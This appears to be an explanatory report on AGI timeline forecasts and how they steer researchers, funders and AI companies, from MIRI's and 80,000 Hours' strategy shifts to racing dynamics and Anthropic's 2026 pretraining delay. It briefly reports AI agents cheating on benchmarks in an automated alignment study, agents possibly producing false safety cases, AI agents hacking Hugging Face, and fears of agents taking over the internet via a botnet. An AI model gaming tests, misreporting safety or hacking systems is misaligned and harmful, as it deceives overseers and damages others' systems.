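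The result depends heavily on the last estimate. Individual answers ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4, work on late AI would be about twice as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt also built a second model, in which work now attracts more work later, and found work on late AI about 50% more valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models and concluded only weakly that early AI deserved more attention.

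Others have since added that people can aim their work better if AGI comes soon, because they already have a good idea which companies will build it, by what methods and under which political leaders. Short timelines also probably carry more risk that work can remove, because they leave less time to make the systems safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses similar reasoning without assuming that AGI is near. Because AGI might arrive before 2030, the paper focuses on safety measures that developers can add to current models and sets aside more foundational research.

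The importance someone assigns to different years can reverse a career decision. *Timelines to what?* considers someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy and then be 40 per cent more effective until 2036. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts 15 per cent of the importance of future decisions about AI before 2029, 25 per cent in the next four years and 20 per cent in the four after that. On these weights, the degree is worth taking. Because effort may do more good on short timelines, the post then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and divides the weight of those after 2036 by three, which makes the degree clearly the worse choice.

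The post warns that these multipliers may be quite wrong, since they come from answers to a somewhat different question in an internal survey. But much smaller multipliers would give the same result. Studying for two years loses 15 points of importance, and the 40 per cent boost afterwards adds 18, so multiplying the early years by just over 1.2 is enough to make the degree a bad choice.

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) replies that this argument leaves out important considerations. Its authors compare futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover, but argue that with more time, people working on these risks can raise more money, train more researchers and learn what is worth doing.

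The note also points out that preventing a takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows, which could still turn out badly. The authors therefore multiplied four probabilities to estimate how good a future without a takeover would be on each timeline. In each cell of the table, the first figure is one author's estimate and the second is the other's.

| If AI doesn't take over, the chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
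| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no tiny group controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| no other global catastrophe | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| people with good enough values holding power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| those values surviving debate and bargaining | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

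The two authors estimate that the future is worth about 30 to 50 per cent more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one. If AI automates its own research very soon, progress afterwards is likely to be fast, making it easier for a few people to seize control. By 2045, they expect China to have a much better chance of leading, and both put the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50 per cent if it does. They estimate that the future is worth 55 to 90 per cent more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2045 one. However, the first author's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, which lowers the 90 per cent figure to about 75 per cent.

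A person who could cut the risk of takeover by one point on the 2035 timeline would therefore need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to do as much good. This adjustment is too small to change the ranking of the invented projects. Applying the second author's values to them, with probabilities of 50, 35 and 15 per cent, raises B from 0.435 to about 0.60, but it also raises A to about 0.75.

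Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that standard, and should focus on short timelines. It advises funders to focus more on 2035, because if AI automates its own research by the end of 2027, there will be too few skilled people and too little time to build organisations that could use tens of billions of dollars well. With more time, a funder can expand gradually and may eventually be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that humans can still control.

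People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, may have reason to focus on even later dates. Their work helps only if AI doesn't take over, and the authors think a takeover is less likely on longer timelines. They recommend dates such as 2045 for this work, but only tentatively, because they also expect to have less influence over AI companies by then.

The authors call the note rough and describe many of its probabilities as "illegible guesses". Before the calculation, they expected longer timelines to lead to better futures. Afterwards, they said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines ahead. Their estimates of the future's value differ by a factor of about three to five, mostly because they disagree about how likely people with good enough values are to hold power. The note gives a good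 reason to include the value of the future in the calculation, but only weak evidence about how large that value is.

### Leaving problems to future AI systems

If AI will soon be able to do most research, much of what people could study now may be better left to it. *Which questions can't we punt?*, posted by Forethought researcher Lizka in February 2026, applies this idea to research on AI strategy. AI and growing public interest may at some point give the world a hundred times its present capacity for such research. Lizka guesses that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Work done before then may add very little unless it informs an earlier decision or helps the AI systems arrive sooner.

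On this view, researchers can postpone designing a legal system for people to share with superintelligent agents, or deciding how to divide up other galaxies. They should instead find out which of today's political checks and balances will stop working once AI does much of the work of government. The post makes an exception for basic concepts, which may take a long time to develop and be harder to automate. It also recommends a quick first answer to many postponed questions, in case the expected help never comes.

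AI may not be able or available to help with a question later, and that possibility sometimes justifies more than a quick answer now. AI might become good at engineering well before it is any good at philosophy, or a company might keep its best systems to itself. If there is an even chance that AI will later do a hundred times as much work on a question, present work on it loses only about half its expected value. If the chance is 90 per cent, it loses about nine-tenths. Useful topics can differ in value by more than a factor of two, so at even odds an important later question may still be a better choice than a minor earlier one.

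Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a group that uses moderately advanced AI to take over a country. Once the group also controls the superintelligence that comes later, nobody else can use it to restore the balance of power. AI could also damage public debate before it can help repair it. The best early step for some problems is to delay them. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would give them time to work out, with AI's help, how to govern space.

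Chances to act can also pass before more advanced AI is available to help. Governments are now setting norms on autonomous weapons, which may influence how large their drone armies become. Political leaders and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already have their jobs. Rules to stop any small group from seizing the US government are easier to agree on now, before it is clear who stands to gain that power.

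Even where AI could help in time, someone has to ensure that decision-makers can use it. Procurement rules may keep the best systems out of government offices, and officials may ignore advice they dislike. Developers must also decide how an AI adviser should behave, for instance if a president gives it an order that may be unconstitutional. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to settle these questions early, but accept that preparation for some technologies that would arrive late, such as nanotechnology, can mostly wait.

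Deferring a problem to AI also assumes that the AI's answer can be trusted. The evidence is encouraging for problems with a clear test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train out known faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat the ideas of 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours each. The agents had an advantage because they could keep improving their methods against the benchmarks, while each person submitted a one-shot idea. The researchers running the study also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of cases and excluded those cases.

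A judgment that a new system is safe overall is much harder to check than a benchmark score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. Human researchers make such mistakes too, but agents can produce far more research than people can review, and errors shared across many of their studies may look like independent confirmation. If the new system then does the safety research on its successor, people also have to judge how well they will be able to check that research, and they need reliable ways to check it before they hand the work over.

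## How have expectations changed what researchers and funders work on?

Several organisations have publicly changed what they work on and cited the approach of AGI as a reason. They usually state the expectation and the new plan clearly enough to compare the two. It is much harder to tell whether the whole field has made similar changes.

### MIRI's move from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has long worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would probably prioritise policy and public communication over research. The main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

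MIRI had changed course before. By its own account, its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", theoretical work on how an intelligent agent reasons and makes decisions. In 2017 it shifted its focus to a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 its leaders wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

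Bourgon gave two main reasons for the latest change. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also gained a little hope that governments might act, because politicians and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected. Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum in 2023 by asking participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan it knew of was worse.

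A shorter timeline explains only part of this. MIRI had expected AGI fairly soon even before GPT-4, and when it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Neither of its last two research programmes had been its main focus for that long, so it would have had time to try another. How difficult MIRI thought the research would be seems to have mattered at least as much as when it expected AGI. Its governance researchers later wrote that understanding such systems well enough to proceed safely could take decades. A group with the same forecast that expected to need only five years would have had good reason to continue its research.

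One person at MIRI dissented in the announcement. They agreed that MIRI could help push for regulation in the short term, but thought it was better suited to research. They wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. They also expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

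The new priorities produced a research agenda of their own. In May 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which sorts about 400 research questions mainly by four scenarios:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them.
- **US National Project:** the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide.
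- **Light-Touch:** private companies carry on with little government intervention.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage rival projects.

The team rated how much risk each scenario carries.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US National Project | high | low | high | high |
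| Light-Touch | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

Most of the agenda deals with the off switch. Its questions include which computing power governments would have to monitor after a halt, and how they could use controls on specialised chips to enforce one for years. The team rates no other scenario lower on any of the risks it compares, so objections have to rest on drawbacks that the ratings leave out. The team concedes two large ones, that an off switch would be difficult to implement and that a halt would delay the benefits of AI. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely, or AGI is distant, will give those drawbacks more weight and find many of the 400 questions less urgent.

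MIRI has since drawn much attention. Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In an anniversary post of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) call it an instant bestseller and report that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence. The forum user rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the campaign's video neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would threaten anyone.

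Support in Washington has also grown, though it is hard to say how much MIRI contributed. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. It classes only about three of them as pushing for safety even at some personal sacrifice. Governments have not agreed to the halt that MIRI wants.

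### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI

80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers, and for years it covered a wide range of causes. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it said it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI, while keeping its existing material online. It wrote that companies could plausibly develop AGI "within the next decade", or "by 2030" in the version it posted on a forum for effective altruists. In both versions, it said that the risks are significant and that fairly little work has gone into reducing them.

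The difference between the two dates matters to the people 80,000 Hours advises. A student who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2025 would finish around the earlier date and about five years before the later one. The difference matters less when deciding whether to specialise. If a danger is large and few people are working on it, a plausible chance that it will arrive within ten years may be enough to justify specialising, and 80,000 Hours didn't claim that AGI was certain or even likely by either date.

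Some of 80,000 Hours' audience objected to how it made the change. *80 000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* criticises a lack of transparency and consultation, and reports that roughly 80 per cent of new podcasts and other content would be about AGI. Another forum user, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to state in advance what would make it return to its broader focus, such as AI investment falling below a set sum or models failing a chosen benchmark by 2030. Such a condition is a trigger, meaning an observable event, fixed in advance, that starts or changes a measure.

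Events in 2026 showed why it matters what an organisation uses as a trigger for changing its strategy. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts how its podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded a video about why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year earlier. By the time he published it, opinion was already moving back towards earlier dates. An organisation that had tied its strategy to experts' median dates might have changed course twice in a few months. Investment and benchmark results are steadier guides, though a benchmark result can be weak evidence of how close AGI is.

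### Two agendas from November 2026

Nikola Jurkovic, who has led workshops on planning for short timelines, has repeatedly revised his own forecasts. In December 2024 he published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, which defines AGI as a system able to do 95 per cent of the remote work that existed in 2022. He later added notes to the post as his median forecast changed.

| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI | Time left |
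| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | end of 2027 | 3 years |
| February 2026 | end of 2029 | nearly 4 years |
| November 2026 | end of 2027 | just over 1 year |

Jurkovic made the February change after his predictions for 2025 proved slightly too bullish and he saw less effect on AI progress and adoption than he expected. He made the November change mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Someone who relied on the February median when starting a three-year project would have planned to finish ten months before that date. By November, the same project was due to finish more than a year after the new median.

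In the 2024 post, Jurkovic advised people to "speedrun everything". The post suggested that anyone planning to spend a year at an ordinary machine-learning company to qualify for a job at an AGI company should consider applying to the AGI company immediately. It advised researchers outside AI companies to multiply the importance of their work by the chance that an AI company would use it. One rough test was whether the company's employees would share the work in their internal chat. Jurkovic also argued that only things that have to happen before AGI matter, because AGI can do the rest.

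Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (13 November 2026) gave a shorter timeline again. Without a deliberate slowdown, he puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, with AI greatly accelerating AI research during 2027. If the leading company doesn't solve alignment during that acceleration, he thinks there is a substantial chance that only a pause or an aggressive slowdown between May and November 2027, 6 to 12 months after publication, could avert catastrophe.

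Jurkovic therefore suggests that people without technical skills press AI companies to slow down voluntarily, or lobby California for a law or executive order. He would lobby the federal government only after a major incident, about ten times as severe as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks technical researchers outside the companies should measure AI progress, the automation of research and the use of computing power, so that there is evidence to base a pause on. They should also investigate dangerous behaviour from inside the companies. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work that is unlikely to produce results in time. He would still keep some people working on alignment in case superintelligence does arrive soon.

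Three days earlier, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had announced a new non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They too expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how quickly the technology improves. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

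In STABL's example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing, and how regulators would have to change. They also plan to measure the benefits and harms of AI as it spreads, study disruption to labour markets, and look for ways to make society more resilient to AI-related harm.

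Both agendas include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement, which is STABL's opening research question and among the things Jurkovic wants outsiders to assess. Each side relies on different evidence. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up applies to well-specified tasks. Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Both results can be right if AI is much better at work that is easy to check. The two sides disagree about whether progress on such work will soon extend to research as a whole. STABL plans to repeat its tests regularly, so some evidence could arrive within Jurkovic's 6 to 12 months.

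Even if they settled that disagreement, a second would remain. Slow adoption, which STABL expects, would be little reassurance about a dangerous system that is still inside the company that built it, and a slowdown in 2027 would not speed up drug trials.

Others shared Jurkovic's alarm. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their predicted dates after METR's report. Among them was the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

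### Has the whole field moved?

We can't answer that question from cases like these, because organisations that change direction write announcements and those that carry on mostly don't. The stated reasons may also be incomplete, since an organisation explaining a new strategy is often also speaking to donors and potential recruits. At the end of 2024, MIRI had about two years of reserves and was uncertain about funding after that (MIRI, 2024), and its earlier announcement had pointed readers to its job listings. This gives MIRI an interest in how its reasons sound, though it doesn't make them insincere.

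Forecasts also tend to change at the same time as other influences on research. After ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, forecasts became shorter, the public became more concerned and politicians took more interest. Any of these changes could have pushed a research group towards policy. MIRI's leaders were also already disappointed with its research by then. Comparing MIRI's work before and after 2023 therefore can't isolate the effect of a changed forecast.

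A March 2025 survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gives some reason to doubt that the wider field had reorganised around imminent AGI by then. In the survey, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). Some of them may still have expected AGI soon by another route, and the survey didn't measure what they chose to work on. It also came before the rapid progress of 2026.

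In July 2026, Narayanan gave a keynote in Seoul at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) addressed widespread anxiety among researchers about how to adapt as AI takes over more of their work. He told them that no single laboratory milestone would suddenly put them all out of work, but that their jobs would change radically. This anxiety is weak evidence that research agendas have changed, because worried researchers may well continue with the same projects.

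People in AI safety disagree about whether their field focuses too much or too little on the near term. One participant in the debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* argues that efforts to reduce existential risk put too much weight on plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Jurkovic complains that most non-technical people aren't working on anything likely to be useful within a year. Both could be right if most projects take between one and ten years, but neither gives a count of projects. Researchers could test these claims better by sorting papers or grants by how soon their results could be useful, then comparing the years before and after forecasts shortened. The papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected might be a starting point.

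Political donations are easier to count, but the reasons for them are no clearer. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported before the 2026 US elections that political action committees (groups that raise money for campaigns) favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Leading the Future, a rival group that opposes AI regulation and started with more than $100 million, reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Donors to the safety groups may expect AGI soon, but they may also be responding to voters' support for regulation or to harms that already exist.

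Even donors who expect AGI very soon don't always put all their money into AI. Two weeks after Mowshowitz wrote that there was no time, his *Giving Tuesday* (2026) included an appeal for $650,000 for Balsa Research, a policy group he works with that had recently hired a shipping policy analyst. He wrote that AI had to be his central focus, but that other things mattered too and people needed hope for the future.

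### The cost to slow research

Shorter time horizons do the most harm to work that takes many years to become useful. MIRI wants a halt partly because alignment may need decades of research, yet it has made that research a lower priority to campaign for the halt. If governments did agree to stop, they would need people who already understood alignment.

A reader who replied to MIRI's announcement made a similar argument about mind uploading, which means running a copy of a human mind on a computer. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people with enhanced minds could solve alignment. The reader argued that if a pause is likely to be short or fragile, researchers should build the field of uploading beforehand so that they can use the time well, but that if the pause lasts indefinitely, they can build it then. Another reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed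 in discouraging people from technical research.

In a 2024 post, Jurkovic accepts that some projects pay off only on long timelines, but says people should value them less than they would if AGI were 20 years away. Toby Ord thinks such advice can go too far when everyone follows it. In an interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages, but rejected the rule that people should work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He would prefer different people to specialise in different time horizons.

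A simple calculation supports him. Suppose AGI comes either early or late, success would be equally valuable in both cases, and the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the effort aimed at that case, as Cotton-Barratt assumed. If *p* is the probability that AGI comes early and *x* is the share of effort aimed at that case, the field should maximise

*p* log *x* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *x*).

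The best choice is to give each case a share of effort equal to its probability. Even at a 65 per cent chance of an early arrival, 35 per cent of the effort should go to the late case. If every researcher instead picks the likelier case, nobody will work on the late one.

The right share for late AGI could be smaller, because people who join the field later can do some of that work. How much smaller depends on how quickly they can start. Newcomers can start evaluating current models within months, but if a theoretical field has stopped training students, it may take years before newcomers can learn it.

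## How do expectations steer AI companies, and can a forecast help fulfil itself?

AI companies plan around AGI much as funders and researchers do, but they are also trying to build it. A company that expects a capability in three years may raise money, hire people and order chips because of that forecast, and the capability may then arrive sooner. The company may instead find the forecast alarming and slow down. Both are examples of reflexivity, in which a forecast affects the events it forecasts.

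### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists were studying how expectations about a technology affect its development long before the current AI boom. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) followed expectations through three cases and concluded that promises turn into requirements.

A promise usually starts out vague. Somebody argues that a new material or machine could solve an important problem, and managers or funders who find the idea plausible give it a budget. Researchers join for the money and the interesting work. The budget also protects them for a while, since sponsors judge early results by what they might lead to. Van Lente studied a research project at the chemical company AKZO and found that expectations both shaped its agenda and protected it.

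Sponsors eventually ask what would count as success, and the researchers answer with a list of functions, a deadline and a cost. The researchers then have to deliver what they had only hoped for. Managers stop asking whether the technology will work and start asking whether it is on schedule. A few rounds of this often narrow the gap between what was promised and what the technology can do, though sometimes the gap never closes.

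By then it is hard to stop, because people have trained for the work, companies have bought equipment and officials have defended the spending in public. Joly and Le Renard (2021), whose case studies cover genetics and nuclear energy, describe how such promises make a new technology seem necessary. Sceptics then have to justify falling behind, and those who want to continue don't have to make a case.

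Nerlich (2017) explains that people who portray a certain future prompt others to act now, for instance by investing, and that those actions bring it closer, though they don't guarantee it. Another of van Lente's cases was the worldwide race for high-definition television. Europe gave up on its own analogue standard, HD-MAC, in 1993 because digital television was overtaking it.

### Moore's law

The usual example of a self-fulfilling forecast comes from the chip industry. In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, then research manager at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals and predicted that the doubling would continue.

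Disco and van der Meulen (2009) argue that Moore's law held so well because people in industry, science and government judged their own and one another's work against it, and aimed at the values it predicted. They say the technical procedures for making chips can't explain why it did. A designer planning a product three years ahead had to assume some number of transistors. If the guess was too low, rivals would have a better chip, and if it was too high, the factories wouldn't be ready. Moore's law gave designers, factories and equipment makers the same number to plan for.

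In the 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association turned this habit into a published roadmap, which listed the technical problems engineers had to solve and the deadline for each. Industry groups in Europe and Asia later joined. Moore's observation had become a requirement in van Lente's sense, since a company that fell behind the roadmap was late by a standard its suppliers and customers shared. Moore himself called the law "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

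However, the industry kept up with Moore's law partly because Moore revised it to fit the industry's progress. He first predicted that the number of components would double every year, then changed this to every two years in 1975. Mollick (2006) agrees that companies turned the predictions into production goals, but thinks the law's record doesn't fully support the praise for its accuracy. People commonly state the law as a doubling "every year or two", which is a very loose prediction. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by 1,024, and doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

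Van Gerven also asks whether the progress was inevitable. Smaller transistors made chips cheaper and faster, so companies had good commercial reasons to shrink them even without a forecast. Moore's law probably did more to coordinate the timing of the work than to cause it.

### AGI as a company goal

Some AI companies were founded on the promise of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so the commitment depends on a forecast. OpenAI did not specify whose forecast would count, which matters when forecasters disagree by decades.

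Anthropic also began with expectations about AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. He soon came to expect serious dangers too, and concluded that a careful company could make the whole industry safer. An employee of either company who stops believing in powerful AI therefore also stops believing in much of the company's reason for existing.

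Companies also use forecasts to set budgets, because a data centre takes years to plan and build. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dwarkesh Patel discussed with Amodei whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power given its own timelines. Suppose a company is considering a data centre that costs $10 billion and will earn $30 billion if a certain capability arrives by 2029, but only $4 billion if it doesn't. The project breaks even when the chance of arrival is about 23 per cent. At 20 per cent the company expects to lose $0.8 billion and builds nothing, while at 30 per cent it expects to make $1.8 billion and builds the data centre, so a modest change in the forecast decides whether the computing power will exist. If several companies decide to build, the extra chips may bring the capability closer.

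This loop makes investment weaker evidence about timelines, even if Sarma and colleagues are right that investors are making informed bets. When forecasters move their dates earlier because of spending that earlier forecasts prompted, they haven't learned anything new about how hard AGI is to build. The new forecast may still be more accurate than the old one, because the money has bought chips.

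### The "deep hype" critique

Some critics think this loop is most of what sustains AGI. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype from "deep hype". Ordinary hype tends to be short-lived because expectations rise, the product disappoints and investors leave. Deep hype lasts much longer because it is about transforming civilisation at some undefined date, so hardly anyone can check the promise now.

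On this account, uncertainty about AGI helps attract investors. Nobody has settled what AGI is, when it will come or how it will make money, so investors with different hopes can all back it. If one use disappoints, a company can move on to another, which the maker of a new kind of insulin can't do. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the imagined AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", a product of the imagination that people don't recognise as fiction because scientists and engineers present it. OpenAI raised what was then the largest funding round by any private technology start-up despite disputes over AGI's definition and feasibility.

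Venture capitalists are central to the argument. They make their money from rare, enormous successes, so a vague promise with no upper limit suits them better than a modest one. Some also present their bets as a duty to protect humanity's future, which makes extreme risk-taking look responsible. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks this makes private companies seem like the natural guardians of AI and democratic regulation seem obsolete.

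Another objection concerns research more than finance. In 2025 Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues urged AI researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's "north-star goal". They argued that the shared term hides disagreement about what people are trying to build, and that the promise of a general system lets developers put off deciding what it is for. They wanted more specific and more varied goals, with more people involved in choosing them.

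The obvious reply is that capabilities have advanced quickly. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI points out that within about four years people went from first trying an AI that understood language to seeing AI make breakthroughs in mathematics and perform superhuman feats of software engineering. OpenAI benefits from that impression, but benchmark results also show rapid progress, and most forecasters had expected slower progress.

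This seriously weakens the claim that nobody can check the promises. Many forecasts now carry dates one or two years away, and the 2026 results have already shown whether some of them were right. The political part of the critique also fits 2026 less well, since the heads of several AI companies have asked for regulation. Amodei acknowledges, though, that such requests have brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

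Fast progress is a good reply to critics who think the promise of AGI is empty, but a much weaker one to those who think the promise is shaping what gets built. If hype brought in the money that paid for chips and researchers, we should expect rapid progress, so seeing it doesn't refute the idea of a self-fulfilling promise. Nor does it show that "AGI" names a single thing, or that building it is a better goal than the alternatives.

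### Racing because others race

A company's beliefs about its rivals can fulfil themselves. The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a belief that is false at first but becomes true because people act on it. If one AI company wrongly believes that another is rushing towards superintelligence, it may speed up its own work. If the other company responds by speeding up too, the belief becomes true.

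The companies' own staff describe something like this. *Pacing the Frontier*, which some of them signed, says that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that going slower would give much-needed time, but that nobody is willing to stop alone.

RogerDearnaley put numbers on this reasoning in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If a company thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if someone else does, then by its own estimate stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely, because the more careful developer would leave the race while the others continued.

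A rival can hold the same view, although at most one company can be right that it is the more careful. If two companies both think this way and each has an even chance of winning, each puts the chance of a good outcome at 70 per cent. Both would prefer a joint slowdown that raised it to 75 per cent. But each estimates that slowing down alone would cut it to 60 per cent, so both keep going.

Countries reason in a similar way. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

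Amodei also argues that competition can make AI safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

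Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, regards that as a poor trade. He argues that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead causes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that the practices at the "top" are still far from good enough. He also notes that, as Amodei admits, a company can push others to improve from second place, though less strongly. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by dropping back and how much that would slow the field, but neither he nor Amodei estimates either amount.

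### Forecasts that prompt a slowdown

The July letter was a response to a forecast. Its signatories warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The letter had 1,134 signatories when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number later reached 1,171. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing these tools before the government got involved.

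Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. He was also concerned that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

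He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This reasoning applies Ord's argument about nearsightedness to a whole industry.

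In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei reported that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

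Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and limited the internal use of one model until it had done more tests. The delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026).

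The measure aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement is a waiting period. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait from every frontier company. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time each version would gain.

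| | Amodei's proposal for the law | Anthropic's own experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period | perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Who could lengthen it | a qualified government agency | Anthropic |
| Median delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2 months | about 2 weeks |
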